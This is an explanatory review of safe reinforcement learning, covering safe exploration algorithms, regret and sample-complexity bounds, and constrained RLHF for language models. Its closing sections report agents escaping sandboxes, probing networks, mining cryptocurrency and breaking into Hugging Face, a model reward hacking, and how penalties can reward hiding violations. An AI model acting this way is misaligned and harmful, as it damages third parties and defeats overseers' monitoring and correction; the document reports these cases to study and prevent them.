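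The new algorithm visits the most uncertain certified cells at the edge of the safe area until it has measured that area accurately enough. The baseline stops expanding once its best policy leads back into the area it has already certified. On a randomly generated 20-by-20 grid, both earned about the same reward. On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, the new algorithm's final policy had an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for the baseline's.

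Stopping early may therefore be harmless in one environment and considerably harmful in another. However, the two methods also estimate safety differently, which could account for part of the gap. The published count of certified cells can't be used to check this, because it is 1,979 and the map has only 1,600 cells. The new algorithm needs more steps than the baseline to expand its safe area, but it takes less computing time. Its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds on the Martian map, compared with 10.73 seconds for the baseline.

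### How SBSRL checks safety with sampled models

ActSafe's worst-case test requires a search through every plausible model, which is usually impossible, so its practical version adds a penalty for uncertainty instead. SBSRL tests each policy on a finite number of models. It draws M possible versions of the dynamics, f_1 to f_M, from the Gaussian process before training. After each episode, it adjusts any sample that has become implausible by moving its predictions to the edge of the plausible range. A policy passes if

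V_c(π, f_m) ≤ b − Δ for every m from 1 to M,

where V_c(π, f_m) is its expected cost under sample m. The margin Δ covers the gap between the true dynamics and the closest sample. If that sample is within ζ of the truth everywhere, a sufficient margin is

Δ = ζ √d · T² C_max / σ,

where d is the number of state variables, C_max the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise.

For the 100-step episodes above, with four state variables and ζ = 0.00001, Δ is 2. A random sample is very unlikely to be that close to the truth. Suppose the bound on the size of the initial model's error is 1. Even if each state variable had a 1% chance of a close enough sample when the initial prediction was exactly right, the paper's formula would require about 2.2 billion samples for 95% confidence. The Gaussian process experiments used 30 samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their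 bound is a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

### A minimum amount of information

Among the policies that pass the safety test, SBSRL chooses the one with the highest predicted reward that also satisfies

E[Σ_t ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖] ≥ I_n.

The left side is the expected total uncertainty that the robot encounters during the episode, and I_n is the minimum required. If the greedy policy meets this condition, SBSRL uses it unchanged. Otherwise, SBSRL gives up just enough reward to gather the required information.

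An exploration bonus, which SOOPER uses, adds the uncertainty to the reward with some weight w. To compare the two approaches, suppose the robot has three safe options:

| Option | Reward | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 12 | 0.5 |
| Side passage | 11 | 3 |
| Unused storeroom | 4 | 6 |

With a minimum of 2, SBSRL chooses the side passage. With a bonus, the robot takes the long route if w is below 0.4, the side passage if w is between 0.4 and about 2.3, and the storeroom if w is higher. In ActSafe's first phase, the robot would go straight to the storeroom, which has the most uncertainty, even if nothing there helps with the task.

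The minimum also doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times as large, w would have to be ten times as large to produce the same choices, while the minimum could stay at 2. The minimum still has to be sensible, because at 4 the robot would go to the storeroom, and at 7 no safe option would qualify.

When no safe policy meets the minimum I_n, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. In the theory, I_n is low enough that, for any policy that passes the safety test, the remaining uncertainty can then change the predicted reward or cost by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during training is safe and exploration ends after on the order of γ³/ε² episodes, where γ is again the information gain.

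SBSRL's final policy has a reward within ε of the best in a restricted set. The policies in this set stay below the cost limit by slightly more than ε + Δ and are connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of policies that also keep this margin. The assumptions resemble ActSafe's, but the starting policy must also have some safety margin under all dynamics consistent with the initial knowledge.

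### SBSRL's experiments

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, with five runs each. It stayed within the limit in every episode and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the model's average prediction was unsafe in both tasks.

These runs drew fresh random errors at every step instead of keeping the same M functions, so the theory doesn't cover them. In a separate comparison, the version with fixed functions also had no violations, and its rewards were similar. It scored −190 on the pendulum, compared with −185 for the version with fresh errors, and both scored −275 on the cart and pole. The theoretical design can therefore work on small tasks, even with far fewer samples than the proof requires.

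To test exploration, the researchers compared SBSRL on the pendulum with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for three episodes before pursuing reward and one that explored for five. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than both. SBSRL's information condition made little difference in the first episode, when the greedy policy already encountered enough uncertainty.

The minimum still needed tuning. A very low value slowed learning, while a very high one soon became impossible to meet. SBSRL then dropped the condition and behaved much as it would have without one, which also reduced reward. A badly chosen minimum can therefore still let SBSRL settle too early, although in theory the choice doesn't affect safety.

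For larger tasks, SBSRL uses five neural networks instead of the sampled functions, and the guarantees no longer apply. In five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the other methods that also did. The comparison included SOOPER, and each task had 25 runs. All the methods started from models trained on existing data, some of which could come from unsafe behaviour.

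The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car in the same set-up as SOOPER's. After training on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, the car learned for 75 more episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the original policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. This supports using several models for safety, but the experiment didn't test how much the information condition contributed to the improvement.

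### Where safe exploration has to stop

Without the side passage, the robot might have no safe way to learn about the slippery floor. It would stay on the long route, and with a fixed choice of route, no other algorithm with the same knowledge could safely do better. Yang and colleagues describe this limit as an equilibrium between what the robot knows and where it can safely go.

A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the robot can remain safe forever, whichever plausible outcome occurs. The algorithm finds the largest such zone under the current model, collects data throughout it, and uses the data to rule out outcomes beyond it. Ruling them out requires a bound L on how quickly the dynamics change. If an action is known to lead to a certain state, another action at distance r from it must lead to a state within L × r of that state. The smaller set of plausible outcomes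 may allow a larger zone, and the process repeats.

At the equilibrium, the model and the zone stop changing. The robot has nothing left to learn inside the zone, and the data from it are not enough to prove that anything outside is safe, so more steps inside the zone would be wasted.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three small, noise-free simulated systems with a safety limit on every state, and no test had a violation. The algorithm found all of the true feasible zone for a simple moving object, 96% of it for a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may understate what is possible, because the algorithm approximates the equilibrium, which takes too much computation to find exactly.

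The equilibrium depends heavily on prior knowledge. For the moving object, the true value of L was 1.73, and the researchers also tried higher values:

| Assumed L | Rounds of expansion | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The sudden drop probably happens because the object's states are whole numbers on a grid. Raising L from 1.9 to 2 makes outcomes two cells away plausible again, and some of them are unsafe. A slightly too cautious assumption can therefore stop exploration almost immediately. Assuming an L below the true value would be dangerous, because the algorithm might rule out outcomes that can happen. The initial safe area mattered just as much, since without a small region where the dynamics were already known, the algorithm found only 0.04% of the true zone.

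Some safe regions may also be cut off from the starting point. If every path to such a region passes through dangerous states, expansion from the starting region will not reach it, and the robot would have to start again inside it. SBSRL's theorem has the same restriction, since it compares the final policy only with policies connected to the starting ones.

A limit on average cost can let the robot explore further, because it can incur some cost on uncertain behaviour and still stay within the limit. Otherwise, exploring further requires better initial knowledge, a new safe starting point or a period in which violations are acceptable, such as ActSafe's warm-up.

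## What OptPess-LP, DOPE and OPSE-LCMDP prove about the price of safety

An experiment can show that a safe algorithm learned slowly on one task, but not whether a better algorithm could have avoided the delay. Researchers have proved bounds on how much reward a learner loses, or how much extra data it needs, to stay safe in small problems and in larger ones with a simple linear structure. Most of these results concern learners that start with a safe fallback policy, as SOOPER does.

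### Regret and the safety margin

Regret is the reward a learner gives up during training compared with the best safe policy. Over K episodes,

regret = Σ_k (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)),

where π* is the best policy within the cost limit and π_k is the policy used in episode k. If π* earns 20 and the fallback policy earns 12, each episode with the fallback policy adds 8 to the regret.

If regret grows in proportion to K, the learner is not improving. If it grows as 100√K, the average loss per episode is 1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 after a million.

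The safety margin ξ is the amount by which the fallback policy beats the limit:

ξ = b − V_c(π_safe).

If the cost limit is 10 and the fallback policy has a cost of 7, the margin ξ is 3. The regret bounds for safe learners get worse as ξ shrinks, and they guarantee nothing at ξ = 0.

As in SOOPER's guarantee, "safe" here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used in training has an expected cost of at most b.

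### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021). The algorithm combines this kind of safety with regret of order √K. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and counts how often each action leads to each next state. Before every episode, it estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from these counts. It then adds an allowance for error to each cost and a bonus to each reward, both of which shrink as the counts grow. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b.

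Early in training, the allowances are so large that no policy qualifies, not even the fallback policy. The learner therefore runs the fallback policy, which is known in advance to be safe, until the estimates improve. OptPess-LP stops doing this once the fallback policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. For example, if the true cost is 7 and the limit is 10, the midpoint is 8.5.

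### How often a bandit learner needs its fallback policy

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, first work out this scheme for a bandit, a problem in which every episode lasts one step. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward and cost are linear functions of that list, so trying one action also gives information about similar ones. (The paper sets a minimum on a utility instead of a maximum on a cost, which is equivalent.)

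The error allowance for a policy π is Cβ(π), where β(π) is the average of √(aᵀΛ⁻¹a) over the actions a that π might take. The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of aaᵀ over all past actions, so β is small for actions that resemble many earlier ones. The factor C is

C = B + R√(d ln(4K/δ)),

where B limits the size of the unknown coefficients and R the size of the noise.

The learner uses the fallback policy whenever

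C β(π_safe) > ξ/2.

Otherwise the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b. The cost estimate can be too high by up to Cβ, and the allowance adds another Cβ, so the pessimistic cost is at most 2Cβ above the true cost. The fallback policy's true cost is b − ξ, so its pessimistic cost is at most b once Cβ is at most ξ/2. The threshold is ξ/2 because this guarantees that at least one policy qualifies.

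If the fallback policy always takes the same action, a unit vector, then β is 1/√(n + 1) after n uses. With d = 2, B = R = 1, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, C is about 6.2. A margin of 0.5 then requires 617 rounds with the fallback policy, while a margin of 0.25 requires 2,471, about a quarter of the training run.

The general bound follows from the fact that each action reduces the uncertainty about similar actions. Over all K rounds, the sum of β² is at most of the order of d ln K. Every round with the fallback policy adds more than ξ²/(4C²) to this sum, apart from a correction for chance if the policy is random. The number of such rounds is therefore at most

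O(d C² ξ⁻² ln(K/δ)).

Halving the margin roughly quadruples this number. C² itself contains the factor d ln(K/δ), so the bound grows with d² and with the square of the logarithm. It still grows slowly with K. In the example with a margin of 0.5, raising K from 10,000 to a million increases the number of fallback rounds only from 617 to 791.

### Why a small margin also slows later learning

Even after the learner stops using the fallback policy, the best safe policy π* may fail the pessimistic test, although a random mixture of π* and the fallback policy can pass. Suppose ξ is 0.5, the true cost of π* is exactly the limit b, and pessimism adds 0.1 to the cost of the fallback policy and 0.6 to that of π*. A mixture that uses π* 40% of the time has a true cost of b − 0.3 and an added cost of 0.3, so its total is exactly b and it passes.

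The algorithm makes the reward bonus large enough for the optimistic reward of such a mixture to match the true reward of π*. The policy it chooses therefore has an optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of π*. This policy can lose much reward only where the estimates are still uncertain, which is also where new data are most useful. The required bonus is 1 + 2B/ξ times the usual one. With B = 1, that is 5 times for a margin ξ of 0.5 and 9 times for a margin of 0.25. A larger bonus makes the learner spend longer on uncertain actions.

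With B = R = 1, the total regret is at most of the order of

d²/ξ² + √(d³K)/ξ,

ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from the fallback policy and the second from learning afterwards. Halving the margin quadruples the first and doubles the second.

### OPSE-LCMDP extends the result to many states

Kitamura and colleagues then extend the method to episodes of H steps in a linear CMDP, where transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in d known features of the state and action. The number of states can be very large. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, scores each action by its optimistic reward plus λ times its pessimistic safety and favours actions with high scores. If even the largest permitted λ fails the safety test, the algorithm runs the fallback policy for that episode. Otherwise it searches for a small λ that passes. It recalculates λ each time, as CPO does with its penalty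 weight.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the algorithm uses the fallback policy in at most O(d³H⁴ξ⁻² ln(KH/δ)) episodes. Ignoring logarithms, they bound the regret by the order of

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ.

An episode with the fallback policy can lose up to H units of reward, so the middle term should probably be H times larger. This would not change how regret grows with K.

The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm for the same problem without a safety limit. The third term is dH²/ξ times as large, which is 1,000 times when d = H = 10 and ξ = 1. With the same values, the bound on fallback episodes is about ten million, even before including constants and logarithms. Like the bounds for CPO and ActSafe, these bounds are too loose to predict how long training will take.

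OPSE-LCMDP is the first algorithm for linear CMDPs to combine safety in every episode with regret that grows more slowly than K, and it runs in polynomial time. The best earlier algorithm allowed total violations of order √K, and its computing time grew as K^H. In small simulated tests, OPSE-LCMDP never violated the cost limit, while the earlier algorithm did. The proofs cover only one cost limit and a fixed starting state.

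### OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+

Two later algorithms improved on OptPess-LP for problems with finitely many states. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) added a second kind of optimism to encourage exploration. It evaluates policies with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, rather than the average estimate that OptPess-LP uses. DOPE stays safe because its cost allowance covers the largest possible difference between the favourable probabilities and the true ones.

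DOPE sets its allowance as if an error in the transition probabilities could change the remaining cost by as much as H at every step. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is too cautious, because remaining costs cannot vary that much at every step of the same episode. Their algorithm, DOPE+, uses a smaller allowance, which improves the regret bound by a factor of √H. They also found a gap in DOPE's proof, which holds only if the allowance never rises as data accumulate. DOPE's allowance can rise, but making it slightly larger fixes the proof without changing the order of the bound.

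The table compares the main regret terms, with S states and A actions. OptCMDP is an earlier algorithm that explores optimistically without pessimism about cost. The last column gives the coefficient of √K when S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and ξ = 5, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Algorithm | Cost regret | Main term of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Up to order H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) | 4,000 |
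| OptPess-LP | 0 | H³√(S³AK)/ξ | 35,800 |
| DOPE | 0 | H³S√(AK)/ξ | 8,000 |
| DOPE+ | 0 | H^2.5 S√(AK)/ξ | 2,530 |

DOPE+ has a smaller bound in the table than OptCMDP, even though OptCMDP doesn't have to stay safe during training. This is because the proof for DOPE+ is tighter, so differences between the bounds partly reflect how tight the proofs are.

The main terms also leave out losses that don't grow with K. The bound on the number of fallback episodes is of order H⁴S²A/ξ² for DOPE and H³S²A/ξ² for DOPE+. In the example, these are 640,000 and 64,000. The full regret bound for DOPE+ contains another term of order H⁵S³A/ξ², about 128 million. The reward per episode is at most 10, so this term equals the maximum total reward from about 12.8 million episodes.

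Liu, Zhou and colleagues also cover the case in which the learner has no safe policy but knows that one exists and knows its cost. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks during training. Its regret is of the same order as OptPess-LP's, and its total violation stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. This total is a signed sum rather than the cost regret, so episodes under the limit offset episodes over it.

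### How the algorithms behaved in DOPE's experiments

Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on small simulated problems, averaging results over 20 runs. In the first, an agent moves around a circle of three states. Staying put earns an amount equal to the state's number but incurs a cost of 1, and the total cost is limited to 3 per six-step episode. (The paper calls the amount earned a cost to minimise, but it is presumably a reward, because otherwise the limit would never matter.) In the second, a wireless station streams media to a device and tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty. It can use a fast or a slow service, but the fast one in at most five of ten steps on average. The fallback policy for each problem was the best policy under a limit one fifth as high.

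OptCMDP learned fastest on the streaming task and also had low regret on the circle, but it violated the limit substantially on both. OptPess-LP never violated it, but it kept using the fallback policy for long stretches, and its regret on the streaming task was still growing linearly at the end. DOPE also had no violations, and its regret slowed to √K growth much sooner. Its results depended only moderately on the fallback policy, and less cautious policies gave somewhat lower regret.

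The published formulas help to explain the delay. In the circle problem with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, OptPess-LP would have to visit each state-action pair that the fallback policy uses at each step about 219,000 times before it could try anything else. With its original allowance, DOPE would need about 7,300 visits. DOPE needs fewer because its allowance is smaller for transitions that have been less random, and in this problem every action always has the same result. OptPess-LP's allowance does not depend on how random the transitions are.

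OptPess-LP's delay differs from premature convergence because the learner, while running the fallback policy, keeps collecting the data that will eventually let it switch to another policy. In practice, a robot might wear out before it has collected enough data to switch.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified three-state problem with 30-step episodes. Over 200,000 episodes and five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the limit.

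### How many episodes it takes to find a good policy

Regret counts every poor episode during training. If only the final policy matters, a better measure is sample complexity, the number of episodes an algorithm needs to guarantee a policy whose reward is within ε of the best.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove bounds for two versions of the problem. If the final policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε, the number of episodes is of the order of

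SAH³/ε².

If the final policy must meet the limit exactly, the number is of the order of

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²),

again ignoring logarithms. Here ζ is the margin of the safest possible policy, so it is at least as large as the margin ξ of any known fallback policy.

The first bound matches the best possible result for problems without a safety limit, so the limit adds almost no episodes when small violations are allowed. The second bound is H²/ζ² times as large, which is 100 times for H = 10 and ζ = 1. With S = 20, A = 4, ε = 0.5 and constants set to 1, the bounds are then 320,000 and 32 million episodes. If ζ is 5 instead, the ratio falls to 4 and the second bound to 1.28 million episodes.

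Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, explain the difference. If the cost estimate is slightly too high, the best policy may appear to break the limit, and the learner must accept a safer one. Mixing in some of the safest policy lowers the cost by at most ζ but can lose as much as H in reward. Removing one unit of cost can therefore lose H/ζ units of reward. To keep the reward loss below ε, the learner must know the cost to within about εζ/H. For H = 10 and ζ = 1, the cost estimate must be ten times as precise as the reward estimate, which requires a hundred times the data.

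Liu, Li and Yang's theorem guarantees "no violation" only for the policy returned at the end. During training, their algorithm underestimates costs to encourage exploration, and the bound on violations is a signed sum, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The returned policy is a mixture of all the training policies, so a single policy taken from it may still be unsafe, as with the averages that Tran and colleagues criticise.

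The regret bound for DOPE+ gives a rough estimate of what it costs to make every training policy safe as well. A random mixture of its training policies meets the limit because each of them does, and its expected shortfall in reward is the regret divided by K. For this shortfall to be at most ε, the main term requires about

S²AH⁵/(ε²ξ²)

episodes. If the fallback policy is as safe as possible, so that ξ = ζ, this is S times Liu, Li and Yang's bound for a safe final policy. In the example with a margin of 5, it is 25.6 million episodes instead of 1.28 million. Some of this factor of 20 may come from looser analysis.

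### Why safe reward-free exploration can look almost free

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In reward-free learning, an agent first explores without a reward, then has to produce a good policy for whatever reward function the user chooses, without collecting more data. The paper's algorithm for finitely many states, Tabular-SWEET, begins with a fallback policy. Once its estimates are good enough, it repeatedly runs the safe policy about which its model is most uncertain, much as ActSafe does in its first phase.

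A limit on average cost makes this possible. If a policy is too dangerous to run all the time, the agent can mix a little of it with the fallback policy, as in the coin-toss example in the ActSafe discussion. The agent can still learn about every part of the environment, but more slowly.

Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that each totals at most 1 per episode. Let Δ be the margin of the safest possible policy on this scale, so Δ = ζ/H, and let κ be the scaled margin of the fallback policy. When only exploration has to be safe, the number of episodes is of the order of

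(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where ε is also on the new scale. Without a safety limit, it is HS²A/ε².

The two expressions differ only by constant factors if the margins are large. But for H = 10 and ζ = 1, Δ is 0.1 and 1/Δ² is 100, the same factor as H²/ζ² in Liu, Li and Yang's result. One factor comes from restricting exploration and the other from requiring a safe final policy. If the later task also has a cost limit, the bound contains a second such factor, and the total increase is 10,000-fold when both margins are 0.1.

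The term 1/κ² doesn't depend on ε, so it becomes negligible as the required accuracy increases, but it can dominate at moderate accuracy. For example, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 1/ε² is 100 and 1/κ² is 10,000.

Reward-free learning also needs many samples even without a safety limit, because the agent has to prepare for every possible reward. On the original scale, its bound without that limit is H³S²A/ε², which is S times Liu, Li and Yang's bound when small violations are allowed. Safety requires extra exploration on top of this.

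| Result | What it counts | What must be safe | Known in advance | Effect of a small margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ and OPSE-LCMDP | Reward lost in training | Every training policy | A fallback policy | 1/ξ in the main term, 1/ξ² in a smaller one |
| Liu, Li and Yang, no violation | Episodes before a good policy | The final mixture | The margin ζ | 1/ζ² in the main term |
| Huang and colleagues | Episodes of exploration without reward | Every exploration policy and the final policy | A fallback policy | 1/Δ² or more in the main term, 1/κ² in a smaller one |

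For environments with many states but a simple hidden structure, Huang and colleagues give a second algorithm whose main term also contains 1/κ². It takes some completely random actions, and it can take fewer of them when the fallback policy is closer to the limit. A margin of 0.1 multiplies the bound by another 100.

### Gaps between the upper and lower bounds

A lower bound on regret gives the loss that no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems. For bandits with a safety limit in every round, Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound of order max(√(AK), 1/ξ²). A loss of order 1/ξ², like the one from using the fallback policy, is therefore unavoidable. The regret bounds of all the safe algorithms they list also multiply √K by 1/ξ, and nobody has proved whether this factor is necessary.

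For problems with finitely many states, the standard lower bound is H^1.5 √(SAK), which comes from problems without a safety limit. The main term for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of H√S/ξ, which is about nine in the example with S = 20, H = 10 and ξ = 5. If the margin ξ is a fixed fraction of H, this factor is of order √S. For OPSE-LCMDP, nobody has proved a lower bound that accounts for its safety requirement, so the extra factor of dH² could be unavoidable or could come from a loose proof.

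The sample complexity bounds are closer to settled. Vaswani and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on the samples needed to find a safe final policy when the learner can use a simulator to sample any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang point out that a learner without a simulator cannot need fewer samples, since its algorithm could also be run on one. They state the conversion from discounted problems to fixed-length episodes without a separate proof. If it holds, their bounds are optimal up to logarithmic factors, whether or not violations are permitted. The lower bounds do not require policies to be safe during training, so the minimum number of extra episodes needed for safety throughout training is still unknown.

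## How the trade-off appears in training language models

A language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and an episode is often one complete answer. In the theorems on safe learning, every unsafe episode counts as harm, but the harm from a language model depends on what its output can do. If the model writes instructions for a crime during a closed training run, usually nobody outside receives them. But if the model is an agent that can run programs and use a network, its actions can affect real computers during training.

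In a closed run, therefore, only the final policy has to be safe. Harmful answers produced during training can even be useful, because people can label them and use the labels to train a second model.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. However, each comparison combines two criteria, how safe an answer is and how well it follows the request. Refusing to explain how to commit a crime is safer than explaining it fully but follows the request less well, so annotators may disagree about which answer is better.

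Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked the two questions separately. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, C. For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model minimises

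−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Rankings alone could not fix this boundary, because adding 5 to every cost would leave every ranking the same.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. They therefore limited the average:

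maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. A violation here means that one policy's average cost is above −d. The algorithm is PPO with a Lagrangian penalty of weight λ. As with the robot among hazards, a policy can meet a limit on the average and still produce some harmful episodes.

### Three rounds of training

The experiments started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote three to six different answers to each prompt, and crowdworkers labelled them. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models and used them to train the language model.

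After the first round, the model answered most of the original safety prompts well, which left few harmful answers to learn from. Dai and colleagues therefore began red-teaming, a search for prompts that still produced harmful answers. COX-Q's cost critic has a similar shortage of unsafe examples, but deliberately causing more violations is much riskier with a physical robot than with a language model.

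Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains imply that evaluators would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

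These gains reflect the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they do not show how much the adjustable penalty contributed. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights is more informative. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, favored one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. The comparison covers only the finished models, so it does not show which method needed fewer answers to learn from.

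The cost model also makes mistakes. It correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the later rounds, perhaps because the red-teaming prompts were harder. Unlike a robot's hazard count, which is exact, the cost model's estimate can be within the limit while the language model still gives harmful answers.

### Methods that followed Safe RLHF

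Several later methods change the penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the scheme to models that also take images as input. It divides the combined reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, so a heavy penalty changes the balance between them without making the update much larger. It estimates cost with a moving average, which smooths noise but adds to the lag of the Lagrangian method. If each new batch has a weight of 0.1 in the average, the limit is zero, and the true cost jumps from −1 to 1, the average stays below zero for six more batches, and λ starts to rise only after the seventh.

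*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead, which removes the lag but brings back the problem of choosing the penalty in advance.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weight and tries to stabilise it. Plain Lagrangian updates may still be oscillating when training ends, which matters because developers release the last model of the run. The paper therefore uses an "optimistic" step, which extrapolates from the latest trend and does not involve favourable guesses about reward. In the usual form of such a step, if the excess cost falls from 20 to 10, the algorithm updates λ as if the excess were 2 × 10 − 20 = 0. The penalty then stops growing before the policy reaches the limit, much as it does with the rate-of-change term that Stooke and colleagues added for robots.

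Other methods change the limit or avoid reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average, and SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer. This means there are no unsafe updates to undo, but each use of the model requires extra computation.

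All of these methods try to make the finished model safer. None of them would stop an agent from doing damage during training.

### An agent that misused its training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an open-source agent that writes software and uses other tools. Its developers report that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

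The agent probed the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were not part of any task, nor were they needed to complete one. In this case, each unauthorised action counts as a violation. The mining also wasted computation by taking processors away from training, though the developers do not say how much computation was lost.

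They responded by sorting the problems in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect limits set by people, and behaviour that was hard to audit or deceptive. They then built a red-teaming system that added temptations and attacks to ordinary tasks, such as an opportunity to finish a coding job by altering protected system files. They also produced examples of safe behaviour on these tasks for later training. In describing the changes, they do not compare violation rates before and after, so it is unclear how well the new data worked.

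### How training can reinforce a violation

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a larger case. In July 2026, during evaluations, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found earlier signs of the same behaviour in training. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common as training went on.

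Faulty tasks were part of the reason. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task from May that depended on online documents the agent had no permitted way to open. The agent tried to reach the internet by an unauthorised route and failed. In other tasks such attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made the agent more likely to try again.

A policy gradient update makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which in the simplest case is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose an agent tries a task 100 times that is impossible to complete within the rules. It fails honestly 99 times, for a reward of 0, and succeeds once by breaking the rules, for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.01, so the violation has an advantage of 0.99 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.01, and the update makes only the violation more likely.

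A penalty for violations can reverse this, but only if the monitor detects enough of them. With a penalty of 2 and a detection rate of 40%, breaking the rules still yields an average reward of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 0 for failing honestly. Honest failure yields more only if the detection rate exceeds 50%. Penalising detected violations also rewards the agent for avoiding detection, whether by behaving well or by hiding what it does.

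CPO measures how much unsafe behaviour each new policy produces in the next batch, so it usually detects an unsafe update quickly. OpenAI had no such measurement for this behaviour. An internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not stop all training of the model and its derivatives until July 25. It has since set severity thresholds that determine whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during a run or wait until the next run.

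### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers of language models sometimes restore a saved policy, which CPO does not do. They regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and can restart training from any of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again.

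The second step was essential because the same environments would probably have taught the same habits. Continuing from the faulty model would have saved the three days, but the developers would have needed a reliable signal to remove habits that flawed rewards had caused.

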